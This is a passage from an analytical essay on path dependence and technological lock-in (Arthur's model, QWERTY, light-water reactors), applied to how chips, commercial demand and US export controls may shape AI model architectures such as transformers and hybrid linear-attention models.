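Timing matters just as much. If B is already 40 machines ahead, buying ten of its rival doesn't change the outcome, because B still leads by 30 and everyone keeps choosing it.

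A late challenger can still win if it improves enough. When A leads by 200, B's natural adopters get 18 more from A than from B, so B must raise its stand-alone value by more than 18 to win them back, a large rise for a design they originally valued at 10. If the value rises by 19, they return to B while A's natural adopters stay with A, and the lead fluctuates again between new limits. B then has an 11 in 42 chance of taking over. A rise of more than 22 would win over everyone immediately.

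Arthur applies this pattern to subsidies, using road and rail as an example. A small subsidy to the excluded option has no effect, while a large one drives out the option that was winning. In the worked example, A would keep its position if each adopter of B received a subsidy of 17, but would lose it if the subsidy were 23. Arthur therefore advises a government with a clear favourite to act at the start, when a small intervention can still change the outcome.

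All of this depends on increasing returns. If the 0.1 were zero, A-lovers would always choose A and B-lovers B, whatever happened before. The government's ten machines would be only 1% of the market after a thousand adopters and 0.01% after a hundred thousand. If returns diminish, a lead tends to correct itself. Hydroelectric power, for example, becomes more expensive as builders use up the best dam sites, which makes other sources of power more competitive.

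### Harmless, unlucky and avoidable lock-in

Lock-in to A does no obvious harm in this example. Half the adopters would have preferred B to win, but the other half would have lost just as much if it had. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1995) complain that economists often mistake evidence of this harmless kind of path dependence for evidence of a harmful kind. They distinguish three degrees of path dependence.

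In first-degree path dependence, an early choice lasts but nobody missed anything better, as when someone who happens to part their hair on the left does so for life. In second-degree path dependence, people chose sensibly with the knowledge they had, but may regret the choice because an alternative later turned out to be better. Third-degree path dependence is an avoidable mistake in which people took or kept a worse option even though a better one was feasible and somebody knew or could have known it.

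Liebowitz and Margolis accept that the harmless and unlucky kinds of lock-in are very common. They argue that avoidable mistakes should be rare, because someone who knows of a better option can usually make money by organising the move to it. They criticise an example of Arthur's in which design A gives its first adopter a payoff of 10 and design B gives its first adopter only 4, but B improves faster and overtakes A after thirty adoptions. Each adopter in the example chooses A, and they never discover that B would have become better.

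Whether that could happen depends on what adopters know and when they receive the benefits. If the payoff depends on the final number of adopters, and everyone can see that the number will be large, they can all choose B from the start. If each person's payoff depends only on earlier adopters, everyone would rather wait than go first. In practice, someone has to pay the early adopters. The owner of a site, a patent or a technology can do this and recover the money from later adopters, and the owner of the better design can afford the larger subsidy. If nobody knows that B is better, ending up with the worse design is a matter of bad luck.

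This argument is a good reply to the claim that increasing returns alone prove that markets fail, but it is less convincing as proof that markets don't fail. When payoffs depend on the final number of adopters, it is stable for everyone to choose B, but also for everyone to choose A, since a person who chose B alone would receive 4. Foresight can even make things worse, as Arthur noted for competing standards. People who expect A to win have a reason to choose it, even if they had little evidence for that expectation.

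Of their examples, Liebowitz and Margolis study video recorders most closely. Sony launched Betamax in April 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. VHS cassettes were larger and held more tape, so they could record for longer at the same picture quality. When RCA began selling VHS machines in the summer of 1977, they could record for four hours, compared with two for Betamax. By the middle of 1979, VHS was outselling Betamax by more than two to one in the United States, and by 1984 every manufacturer except Sony had adopted it. Increasing returns may have hastened Betamax's decline, but they did not protect its early lead. The Santa Fe Institute's profile *W. Brian Arthur* cites Facebook's victory over Myspace as an example of increasing returns, though Myspace, like Betamax, was the early leader.

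Politics and markets could influence the design of AGI even if nobody makes an avoidable mistake, because they could determine which of two equally good designs gets built. Liebowitz and Margolis argue that forces such as foresight and owners with money to spend prevent harmful lock-in. If they are right, the same forces would help developers abandon a politically favoured design when a better one came along. Politics should then have its most lasting effects where rival designs are close in quality, or where nobody can tell which is better.

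### The QWERTY dispute

The best-known test case is the keyboard. In the account made famous by *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985), the Milwaukee printer Christopher Sholes spent years rearranging an alphabetical keyboard because the typebars, the metal arms that carried the letters, tended to jam when struck in quick succession. The gun maker Remington took on the machine in 1873, but at the start of the 1880s the United States still had little more than 5,000 QWERTY typewriters. Rivals were selling machines without typebars, some with a keyboard that David considers more sensible. But between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of those machines began to offer QWERTY too.

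David explains this by three features of the system. Typists and keyboards had to match, so a typist wanted to learn whatever layout employers owned. Each new user made the QWERTY system cheaper for the others to use. Manufacturers could change their keyboards at little cost, but typists couldn't easily unlearn a layout, so manufacturers adapted to the typists. Touch typing, which arrived in the late 1880s, used Remington's keyboard from the beginning.

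David models the process as repeated draws from an urn of coloured balls. Someone draws a ball at random, then returns it with another of the same colour. Each colour stands for a keyboard, and each draw stands for a typist deciding which one to learn. In the simplest version, which starts with one red and one blue ball, the share of red eventually settles, but it may do so anywhere between none and all. One colour takes over completely only if the reinforcement is stronger than this. An early lead can therefore permanently affect market shares without eliminating the rival.

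David also claims, more controversially, that the industry standardised on the wrong system. He cites US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which typists retrained on August Dvorak's rival layout became fast enough to repay the cost of their retraining within ten days of full-time work. If that were right, almost every employer would have ignored a quick profit for decades, and QWERTY would be an avoidable mistake.

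The evidence that QWERTY is inferior to Dvorak's layout is poor. *The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) found almost none. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Galbraith and Kay, 2025) reports that Dvorak, then a lieutenant commander, conducted and wrote up the Navy's 1944 study himself, although he stood to earn licence fees from the layout. In 1956, a US government study of 20 typists found no justification for switching. That sample was small, but retraining a country's typists would require better evidence than Dvorak had.

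Galbraith and Kay also argue that QWERTY was an excellent design for the first machines. Adjacent typebars were the most likely to jam, and Sholes appears to have assigned them letters that rarely occur together in English. In Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*, which has about 145,000 words, letters on adjacent typebars occur together 146 times with QWERTY and 2,358 times with Dvorak's layout.

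From this and later evidence, Galbraith and Kay conclude that QWERTY isn't a case of path dependence. They point out that computer users can now rearrange their keys with free software but hardly ever do. However, users who switched would still have to retrain their fingers, which is the difficulty David emphasised. Galbraith and Kay also suggest that QWERTY survives because it makes good use of alternating hands and so remains fast. Their comparison covers only the ten most common letter pairs and five most common triples in English, so it can't show that someone designing a keyboard from scratch today would arrive at QWERTY.

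Laboratory evidence also counts against the harmful kind of lock-in. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) quotes the economists Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan, who set up experimental markets in 2009 and found no case of people staying with an inferior product. They concluded that this kind of lock-in is more a worry for theorists than a problem in real markets. But participants in a short experiment haven't spent years learning to type or paid for a factory, so the result is weak evidence about how such commitments keep real users from switching.

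QWERTY is a good example of persistence. Sholes designed the layout in the 1870s to solve a mechanical problem with typebars, and people still use it on phones, which have none. It is a weak example of market failure because, if it slows typing, the effect is too small for researchers to agree that it exists.

### From submarines to power stations

Nuclear power is a closer parallel to the proposal, because its specialised military use came before its general civilian one. Most power reactors use ordinary water, called light water, to carry away heat and to slow the neutrons that sustain the reaction. Other designs use heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, or combine a gas coolant with graphite. In *Nuclear Power Reactors*, Cowan (1990) attributes the success of light water largely to its early adoption and heavy development by the US Navy, which wanted a compact reactor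 for submarines.

Cold War policy extended the Navy's choice of light-water reactors to civilian power. The United States wanted a working power station quickly, partly for prestige, and adapting naval technology was the fastest way to get one. The resulting plant opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957. The United States also promoted light-water reactors in Europe, where Britain and France were developing gas-cooled reactors, and supplied the enriched uranium that light-water reactors need. By the time other designs were ready to compete, builders had years of experience with light-water reactors.

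The Navy's purchases correspond to the government's ten machines in Arthur's model. A detailed history can support a stronger conclusion than the one-in-three chance in the worked example, because it can trace the experience and the money from one project to the next. NEI Magazine's *Pressuring light water* accepts Cowan's explanation and adds that gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate in the first years of civilian nuclear power. It attributes the choice of light water largely to factors outside the technology.

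Cowan also says that engineers consider light water inferior to other designs. This is harder to establish because light water received decades of work and the other designs received much less. Liebowitz and Margolis make a similar objection about electric cars. Electric cars might be better than petrol cars by now if manufacturers had developed them continuously since 1900, but nobody can prove or refute this because it depends on knowledge that was never acquired. The proposal about AGI relies only on the fact that a submarine's needs affected the design of power stations on land, where compactness mattered far less.

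Reactors may be unusually prone to lock-in. Each one is expensive, takes years to build and has to satisfy a safety regulator, so a utility has good reason to buy a type that others have already tested. Even so, lock-in was not complete. Canada developed and kept building its own heavy-water reactors, which suggests that a country willing to support a separate design can sustain it for decades.

### Measuring path dependence in car engines

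A single history can't show how common such effects are, and historians may prefer to study cases where accidents mattered. Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016), in *Carbon taxes, path dependency and directed technical change*, looked for path dependence across a whole industry. To study what led a firm to invent more of one kind of technology than another, they collected car makers' patents from 80 countries over several decades and divided them into dirty patents, for internal combustion engines, and clean ones, for technologies such as electric, hybrid and hydrogen cars.

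Firms that faced higher fuel prices, including tax, produced more clean inventions and fewer dirty ones. Firms with many past clean patents also tended to keep inventing clean technology, while those with many dirty patents tended to continue with engines. Inventions elsewhere in the industry had a similar effect, as knowledge spilled over between firms.

This is some of the best evidence that policy can change the direction of invention, because it covers many firms that faced different prices and measures how past invention influences later invention. It also suggests how temporary policies could have lasting effects. If a fuel tax leads a firm to invent a better battery this year, further work on batteries becomes more attractive next year, even if the government later cuts the tax.

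But the study also shows firms changing direction when prices change, so their history hadn't completely locked them in. Aghion and colleagues simulated how far carbon taxes would have to rise for clean technology to overtake dirty technology, which assumes that a large enough tax can overcome the inherited lead. The study also uses patents to measure invention, and an industry can change its research long before it changes its products.

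### How well AI research fits the model

AI research has some increasing returns. Teams that train transformers produce code, published tricks and experienced engineers, all of which make the next transformer easier to build. Chip makers can then adapt their products to the design. These returns may level off, though, because the thousandth team to train a transformer probably teaches the field less than the tenth did. Arthur points out that if the benefits of further adoption level off, two technologies can share a market.

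In Arthur's model, adopters keep their machines until they wear out, whereas an AI company trains new models frequently and could change the design each time. Its data centres, chips, software and skills last longer and could tie it to a design. Software is becoming less of a constraint now that AI can quickly translate large programs such as Bun into other languages.

QWERTY lasted partly because typists need a familiar keyboard. This need for compatibility is mostly absent between an AI model and its users, who can get an answer from a chatbot without knowing what kind of neural network produced it. The need is much stronger between AI agents that work together, because they can exchange work only if they follow the same protocol. This favours the middle version of the proposal, which concerns how developers connect systems, over the strong version, which concerns the inside of the model.

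The number of adopters also matters. In the worked example, one design takes over only after hundreds of adopters, on average, have chosen. Only a few companies can afford to train the most capable models, so a single decision by one of them, or a rule affecting one, could matter more than any individual choice in Arthur's model.

Those few companies are also rich enough to investigate designs they don't use. In Arthur's model, nobody develops the design that has fallen behind, because each adopter takes the best one available at the time. But an AI laboratory can train small versions of several designs and keep the most promising. A company that finds a better one can keep it secret and profit from it, which is the kind of incentive Liebowitz and Margolis rely on. However, some designs may work well only at great scale or after years of refinement, and small trials would not reveal this.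 A laboratory could then reject the better design for good reasons and never find out, which Liebowitz and Margolis's scheme would count as bad luck rather than an avoidable mistake.

Arthur's result also depends on adopters having different preferences. If they all have the same preferences, the order in which they arrive makes no difference, because the first chooses whichever design is more attractive at the time and the rest follow. The leading AI companies are close to this case, since they all want the most capability from a given amount of computing power, and competition pushes them in the same direction. Small accidents would therefore matter less than in the worked example, while events that changed which design was more attractive at the start, such as an export ban or a very large public contract, would matter more.

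The transformer's history shows that a lead in AI can disappear quickly. In the mid-2010s, the standard networks for language were recurrent ones, which process a text one word after another. Researchers had worked on them for decades and built tools and products around them. A team at Google published the transformer in 2017, and within a few years it had replaced recurrent networks in nearly all leading language models. During training, a transformer can process all the words of a passage at once, which made it a better match for the graphics chips that laboratories already owned (an instance of what researchers call the hardware lottery). The laboratories could therefore keep their chips when they abandoned an architecture they had spent years developing.

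## How available chips and software select AI designs

A design that ran badly on the chips laboratories already owned would have had much less chance of being adopted than the transformer, however good it was. In *The Hardware Lottery*, the computer scientist Sara Hooker (2020) argues that a research idea can win because it suits the hardware and software of its time, not because it is better than its rivals.

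The hardware lottery bears on the third link of the chain, where a change in chips, money or law alters how engineers design AI. If chips select designs, anyone who changes the chips, which could include a government, can influence AI.

### From video games to transformers

Hooker's earliest example is the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed in 1837. Babbage never completed it, partly because workshops could not make the parts precisely enough, and the idea became practical only with electronic components about a century later.

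By 1989 researchers had both backpropagation, which lets a neural network learn from its mistakes, and convolutional networks, which recognise patterns in images. Yet deep networks became popular only in the early 2010s. Hooker blames much of the delay on ordinary processors, which were good at following varied instructions one after another, whereas a neural network needs an enormous number of similar multiplications that can be done at the same time. LISP and Prolog, the main languages of AI research until the early 1990s, also contributed to the delay because they suited logical rules and made neural networks awkward to write.

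The chips that suited neural networks were first developed for video games. A graphics processing unit (GPU) draws a moving scene by repeating simple arithmetic for many points at once, and in the 2000s researchers began using GPUs for neural networks. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a neural network to recognise cats. Hooker recounts that a year later another team did the same task with a few GPUs.

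Transformers suit these chips better still, because most of their work consists of multiplying large matrices, which are grids of numbers. A GPU can work out each entry of the result separately, so it divides the job among thousands of small processors. A transformer's attention mechanism, which lets each word draw on other words in the text, computes

softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V.

Each word has one row in each of the three matrices. Its row in Q is a query, which represents the kind of information relevant to the word. Its row in K is a key, which works like a label, and its row in V holds the information that the label describes. Multiplying Q by the transpose of K compares every query with every key in one operation. Dividing the resulting scores by the square root of d, the number of entries in a query, keeps them in a manageable range, and softmax turns each word's scores into weights that add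 up to one.

The success of neural networks then changed the chips. Google's tensor processing unit (TPU), which engineers designed alongside the company's TensorFlow software, performed 30 to 80 times as many operations per watt on neural networks as the ordinary chips of its day. According to Yazdanbakhsh's *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025), chip makers now prioritise AI over traditional scientific computing. Yazdanbakhsh worries that chips made for transformers could marginalise AI designs, such as text diffusion, that might be better in the long run.

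Hooker gives the capsule network as a recent example of an idea held back in this way. Capsule networks recognise images by tracking how the parts of an object fit together, using operations that today's chips and software perform slowly. Designing a special chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two or three years. Few investors would pay that for an idea that has not worked at scale, and without the chip its supporters can't easily show that it can.

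Software can also tie researchers to a chip. In *The Grand Illusion*, Mince, Dinh and colleagues (2023) ran just over 60 functions from each of three popular programming libraries on a GPU and a TPU. On the TPU, 44% of the PyTorch functions failed wholly or partly, compared with 8% on the GPU. Of those that ran on both chips, 81.4% were more than ten times slower on the TPU. One sorting function took 0.16 milliseconds on the GPU and almost a second on the TPU. The 20 most popular functions failed about as often as the rest.

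Only 3% of the functions from JAX, a library designed with TPUs in mind, failed on the TPU, and 92% ran faster there than on the GPU, so the chip itself was not the main obstacle. Much of the work of changing chips in 2023 was therefore writing software, which is the part that AI is most likely to reduce.

A post on the blog of SIGARCH, a professional society for computer architects, makes the opposing case that deep learning won fairly by producing results on big machines. It argues that a common type of hardware speeds everyone up, because improvements accumulate, and lets ideas compete on more equal terms. This is convincing for ideas that rely on matrix multiplication, but such hardware doesn't help an idea such as capsule networks. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out that researchers can also influence chips by writing algorithms for hardware that is not yet common, which creates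 a market for it.

Every chip favors some AI designs over others, so researchers can't compare designs on neutral hardware. They can come closer to a fair comparison by training each design with the same number of arithmetic operations, regardless of how fast a particular chip performs them. This method can't correct for the years of tuning that transformers have already received.

### How far rival designs have got

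Attention requires a lot of computation and memory for long texts. Doubling a text's length quadruples the number of comparisons, and the model has to store the keys and values of everything it has processed.

State-space models and linear attention replace this growing store with a memory of fixed size. One form of linear attention is Gated DeltaNet, which Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, use in a slightly extended version. Its memory is a matrix S, which changes with each new token:

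Sₜ = αₜSₜ₋₁(I − 2βₜkₜkₜᵀ) + vₜkₜᵀ.

The number αₜ, between 0 and 1, scales down the memory's old contents. The bracket weakens or reverses the value stored under the key kₜ, depending on the size of βₜ, and the last term stores the new value vₜ under the same key. To read the memory, the model multiplies it by a query. In Merrill and colleagues' comparison, standard attention needs 512 mebibytes of memory per layer at about 32,000 tokens, while Gated DeltaNet needs about one.

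Being able to reverse a stored value helps with tasks such as tracking whether someone has flipped a switch an odd or even number of times, which transformers handle unreliably. But a fixed-size memory loses detail, so models that rely on it alone copy passages and recall exact names poorly. Purely recurrent models of this kind have also remained small, with fewer than 15 billion parameters, according to *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (2026).

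Hybrids, which use linear attention in most layers and full attention in a few, have been much more successful. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) found that the linear layers help construct the query and the full-attention layers look up the answer.

Olmo Hybrid provides one of the closest comparisons between a hybrid and a transformer. The Allen Institute for AI had trained Olmo 3, a seven-billion-parameter transformer. Merrill and colleagues replaced three quarters of its layers with Gated DeltaNet and kept most of the training the same. The hybrid reached the same score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, with 49% fewer training operations, and predicted web text equally well with 35% fewer. It was worse at writing code after the first stage of training, but led in every main category after the next stage.

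On a test with texts of 64,000 tokens, the hybrid scored 85.0 and Olmo 3 scored 70.9. But the hybrid also used a different method of adapting to long texts. With Olmo 3's method, it scored 76.9, so the architecture alone accounts for less than half of the gain.

Other comparisons gave similar results. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi Linear*, compared models with 48 billion parameters trained with the same recipe, and found that a hybrid beat full attention on every task they tried. The hybrid also cut the key-value cache by up to 75% and produced text up to six times as fast with a million tokens of context. *Every Attention Matters* (2025) reports that hybrids outperformed full attention across a range of training budgets, and that even a model with seven linear layers for each full one did well at the larger budgets. *Mamba-3* (2026) reports that a pure state-space model was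 2.2 percentage points more accurate than a transformer at 1.5 billion parameters.

In theory, adding even exponentially many linear layers to a given number of full-attention layers brings only a marginal gain, according to *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026). Merrill and colleagues, however, prove that a hybrid can solve some problems related to running code that neither kind of layer can solve alone. These proofs concern what a network could compute in principle, so the training comparisons are better evidence about which design a laboratory should choose.

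In April 2026, Merrill and colleagues wrote that there was no consensus on whether hybrids were worth the cost and risk of switching. Three months later, Moonshot AI in China released Kimi K3, a hybrid with 2.8 trillion parameters. In *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Raschka counts 69 linear layers among its 93 and describes K3 as essentially a scaled-up version of Kimi Linear, a model less than a fiftieth its size. In November, the remaining 24 layers were replaced in K3.1 Pro with sparse attention, which selects up to 2,048 earlier tokens to use at each step.

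GLM-5.3-Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 are also hybrids with linear attention. Google's Gemma 4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss use a milder mixture, in which some layers use only a limited stretch of the preceding text. K3's developer reports that it trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic and OpenAI haven't published the internal designs of those models, so outsiders can't tell whether the best systems are hybrids too.

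#### Text diffusion and neuromorphic chips

An ordinary language model writes one token after another, whereas a text diffusion model starts with blanks and fills in many at once. Open diffusion models write about 2.5 times as fast as ordinary models of similar accuracy, and developers of commercial ones report up to ten times the speed. But by a widely cited estimate, diffusion models needed 16 times as many operations to train. In *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) trained about 1,700 small models to check this estimate.

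| Diffusion model | Training operations compared with an ordinary model |
|---|---|
| Whole text at once, older scoring method | 17.8 times |
| Whole text at once, exact scoring | 12.8 times |
| Blocks of 32 tokens | 7.8 times |
| Blocks of 8 tokens | 4.6 times |
| Blocks of 4 tokens | 3.0 times |

The older scoring method scored models as if they filled in the blanks in random order, but in use they start with the blanks where their predictions have the highest confidence. The rest of the improvement came from a more efficient network and from generating text one block at a time, with the tokens in each block generated in parallel. Smaller blocks take less compute to train, but they make generation slower because the model comes closer to writing one token at a time.

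Wang and colleagues chose their block sizes to suit GPUs. Nvidia's H100 can do about 300 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte from memory. An ordinary model serving 16 users does only about 16 operations per byte, so most of the chip's arithmetic units sit idle. Using blocks of 16 tokens raises this to about 256 operations per byte, enough to keep most of the units busy.

Text diffusion is at an earlier stage than hybrids. Training Olmo Hybrid took roughly 2,500 times as many operations as the training runs used for the table, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) suggests that another kind of diffusion might eventually overtake ordinary training, but its evidence comes from models with at most 570 million parameters. Text diffusion is also less of a departure from current designs than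 it sounds, because Wang and colleagues' diffusion models are transformers.

Neuromorphic chips are the most radical alternative and have made the least progress. Their units imitate nerve cells by staying inactive until a signal arrives. This can save energy, but it poorly suits large, regular matrix multiplications, and no leading language model runs on these chips. Seol (2026), in *The Giant Hippocampus*, argues that the economics of GPUs made the transformer "the path of least resistance" and that developers mistook this convenience for a discovery about intelligence. Seol's main evidence is the brain, where vision, hearing and movement depend on differently structured regions. This shows that a varied design can work, but not that it would beat a transformer for the same money. Brains also evolved under limits on energy and space that data centres don't share.

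The transformer's rivals that succeeded did so largely by adapting to existing chips. The steps in a modern linear layer are linear, unlike those in older recurrent networks, so engineers can combine a whole stretch of them into a few matrix multiplications. Zhang and colleagues wrote an algorithm that does this efficiently. Mamba-3's designers gave the chip up to four times as many operations to do without noticeably slowing the model down. So it now looks fairly easy to change the transformer's internal design, but much harder to stop relying on matrix multiplication.

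### Whether AI makes it cheaper to switch

A new kind of layer needs new kernels, the small programs that carry out an operation efficiently on a particular chip. Writing them used to require scarce specialists. Kimi (2026), Moonshot's AI brand, reports that an early version of K3 did most of the team's kernel optimisation late in the model's development.

Moonshot also gave several models up to 24 hours each to speed up kernels, including those for K3's own linear attention, on Nvidia GPUs and on a chip from another maker. K3 performed about as well as Claude Fable 5. In another test, K3 wrote a GPU compiler, which turns a programmer's code into instructions for the chip. The compiler matched or beat established tools on the benchmarks it supported. This is fairly direct evidence that AI reduces the obstacles that Mince and colleagues measured. But Moonshot had already chosen K3's architecture,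 so the kernels show only that AI made that choice easier to carry out.

K3 then spent 48 hours designing a chip for a tiny model with its own architecture. In simulation, the chip produced more than 8,700 tokens a second. The design uses a 45-nanometre library, based on manufacturing technology from the late 2000s. Nobody has made the chip.

The largest rewrites are of ordinary software. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026) describes how one engineer supervising Claude translated Bun's roughly 535,000 lines into the language Rust in 11 days. GitHub rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, November 2026) reports that one engineer did most of this work with a team's support. The engineer put the AI bill at about $120,000 and estimated that the job would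 once have taken a whole team a year or two.

In projects like these, engineers can check the new program against the old one because both should do the same thing. They can't check a new model architecture this way, because the model must learn new weights and its answers will differ from the old model's. The developer finds out whether those answers are better only after expensive training.

AI can help with that research too. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested whether AI could choose good experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 designed experiments and drew conclusions for eight open-ended AI research tasks, while a fixed coding agent ran them. Claude used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by 24 recruited experts. This efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. An agent with this skill could explore unusual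 designs with less computing power, but *TasteVal* did not test whether a laboratory would move its main model to a new architecture.

METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, estimated in its November 2026 report *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speedup to AI's help with research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The estimate concerns the speed of progress, which could come entirely from better training of the same architecture.

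Faster research can discourage switching, because the existing design improves while engineers work on the new one. Suppose a laboratory's current design doubles in efficiency every D months, and moving to a rival takes T months. By the time the rival is ready, the old design will be 2^(T/D) times as efficient as it was, so the rival's advantage must be larger than that. The table uses Olmo Hybrid's saving of 49% on MMLU, which makes it 1.96 times as efficient, and invented values for D and T.

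| Old design doubles every | Switching takes | Old design would have improved | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 6 months | 1.41 times | Switch |
| 6 months | 6 months | 2.00 times | Stay |
| 6 months | 3 months | 1.41 times | Switch |

AI therefore makes switching more attractive only if it speeds up the switch more than it speeds up work on the old design. The calculation assumes that progress on the old design is useless for the new one. In practice, better training data and post-training would mostly carry over, so switching is more attractive than it appears in the table.

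A design that needs its own chip is much harder to make competitive. If the chip takes 30 months, the old design will by then be 5.7 times as efficient at the slower rate of progress and 32 times as efficient at the faster one. Engineers could also improve the new design during that time, but without the hardware it needs. AI-run research might therefore make the industry less dependent on transformers but more dependent on GPUs.

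Some of the cost of switching falls even without help from AI researchers. Developers can convert a trained transformer by replacing most of its full-attention layers, then training it further to recover lost performance. *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) treats choosing which layers to keep as the central problem. A 32-layer model has more than ten million possible sets of eight layers to keep, too many to try them all. Conversion is cheaper than training a new model from scratch, but it still requires a trained transformer.

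AI cannot replace a factory or a data centre by writing code, and the equipment companies already own also affects new designs. Kimi, for example, recommends running K3 on groups of at least 64 closely connected chips. Staffing is less of an obstacle than it was because AI can do some work that once required specialists, but experienced engineers still decide which large training runs to pay for.

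Research agents could also repeat the hardware lottery. They learned from papers and code in which transformers dominate, and they run their experiments with existing kernels and chips. If an unfamiliar operation is slow, an agent trying to save computing power has a sensible reason to drop it. This is a conjecture, but researchers could test it by giving the same agents simulated chips that favour different operations and seeing which designs they pursue.

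In *When Digitalization Transforms Itself*, Schieferdecker (2026) expects new path dependencies as AI takes over software production, because control over the AI that writes software becomes strategically important. A laboratory that relies on its own model to write kernels and do research may find that the model works best on designs like its own.

### Accident, commerce and politics

The hardware lottery shows how chips can influence AI design, but the influence doesn't have to be political or begin with AI. People bought GPUs to play games. The researchers who found another use for them were lucky, and Nvidia later adapted its products because AI companies were willing to pay. Public reactions to face recognition or news feeds played no part in this. A complete history of the hardware lottery could therefore be correct even if the social and political effects of narrow AI don't shape the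 design of the first general AI systems.

The TPU is a better case for the proposal, because it came partly from the popularity of a narrow system. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi et al., 2017) reports that Google began the project in 2013 after projecting that speech recognition would double the computing its data centres had to do if people used voice search for three minutes a day. The economic effect of a narrow AI system thus changed the chips. Google later trained transformers on later versions of the TPU.

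The next step, from the TPU to the design of transformers, is weaker. GPUs already favoured designs that rely on matrix multiplication, so the TPU made those designs cheaper to run rather than making a new kind practical. The transformer might well have looked the same if Google had never built the TPU.

The move to hybrids also has a commercial explanation. Raschka sees most of the changes in K3 and similar models as ways to make them cheaper to run. Handling long texts matters to customers who use general models as agents on large programs and document collections, so in this case general systems, rather than narrow AI, create the demand that influences their successors.

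Politics could affect AI designs through the same mechanism only by changing which operations the available chips run efficiently. Export controls might do this if, for example, they left buyers with chips that had enough arithmetic capacity but too little memory. The adoption of hybrid designs is not enough to show that this has happened. Chinese laboratories built K3, Qwen3.5 and GLM-5.3-Flash under export controls, but Nvidia, IBM and the Allen Institute for AI also built hybrids in the United States, where buyers faced no such restrictions.

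## From face recognition to chip controls to model design

US export controls are the best-documented case in which all four links might appear together. The United States blacklisted Chinese makers of face-recognition software in 2019, and in 2022 it limited the chips that anyone in China could buy. Nvidia produced a slower chip for the Chinese market, and the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek trained a general language model on it. The US government and DeepSeek have both published their reasons, so each step can be tested separately.

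### The blacklist of October 2019

The US Commerce Department keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that may not receive US goods or technology without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019) added 28 Chinese organisations on 9 October 2019. Twenty were police bodies in the Xinjiang region and eight were companies. Radio Free Asia's *US Blacklists 28 Chinese Entities Citing Rights Abuses in Xinjiang* describes Hikvision and Dahua as global leaders in video surveillance, iFlytek as a maker of voice-recognition software, and SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu as AI firms. The three AI firms were best known for face recognition. The other two companies worked on forensic data analysis and nanotechnology.

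The bureau linked all 28 to repression, mass arbitrary detention and "high-technology surveillance" of Uighurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities. It did not name face recognition. The police bodies might well have been listed without any AI, but the companies were listed because of what they sold, so the government was acting on a political effect of narrow AI.

The action restricted chip supplies only for the organisations on the list. They now needed a licence for every item covered by US export rules, and the bureau intended to refuse licences for most items. Any other Chinese company could still buy Nvidia's best chips. DeepSeek did not yet exist and has no connection with the Xinjiang listing, so the blacklist can have influenced its models only by helping to bring about the wider controls that followed.

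### Why the United States restricted chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required exporters, from October of that year, to get a licence to send advanced computing chips to anyone in China, and the bureau would refuse most applications. The rule also covered chipmaking equipment and parts for supercomputers.

Most of the bureau's explanation concerns weapons. The bureau said China was already using advanced computing to improve the design and testing of nuclear weapons and missiles, to speed up military planning, and to improve autonomous systems for radar, signals intelligence and jamming. It then adds that Chinese authorities were using AI tools to monitor and track citizens without regard for their rights.

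The same rule tightened the restrictions on 28 organisations already on the Entity List, a different group from the 28 listed in October 2019. The bureau gives the original grounds for listing sixteen of them, all of which involved supercomputing, nuclear work or support for the Chinese armed forces. Five came from the Xinjiang listing: Dahua, iFlytek, Megvii, SenseTime and Yitu. Hikvision, the largest of the surveillance companies, was not among the 28.

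The chip controls would probably have happened without face recognition, because the military reasons look sufficient by themselves and the surveillance reason does not. In 2019, the government restricted named organisations over repression in Xinjiang. It restricted the whole country once it was also worried about weapons. The technical limits also suggest that military concerns mattered more. The bureau defined a supercomputer partly by its speed in double-precision arithmetic, which matters for simulating explosions but very little for recognising faces. When it revised the chip limits in 2023, it exempted chips that are neither designed nor marketed for data centres, except the most powerful ones. A camera or a small police server can recognise faces with one of the exempt chips.

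Official reasons are imperfect evidence of motives, though. Officials write them with courts, allies and Congress in mind, and a human rights argument may persuade people whom a military one would not. Reports from Xinjiang may also have hardened opinion in Washington for years before the controls, and the text of a rule would not show that. Concern about surveillance was probably a contributing reason for the chip controls, but not the decisive one.

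Military AI is a more plausible cause of the 2022 chip controls than face recognition. Systems for jamming or signals intelligence are also narrow AI, and they were close to the centre of the argument for the controls. The bureau said China was already using them. But it mentioned them alongside nuclear design, which needs fast computers with or without AI, so it is hard to tell how much these systems contributed to the rule.

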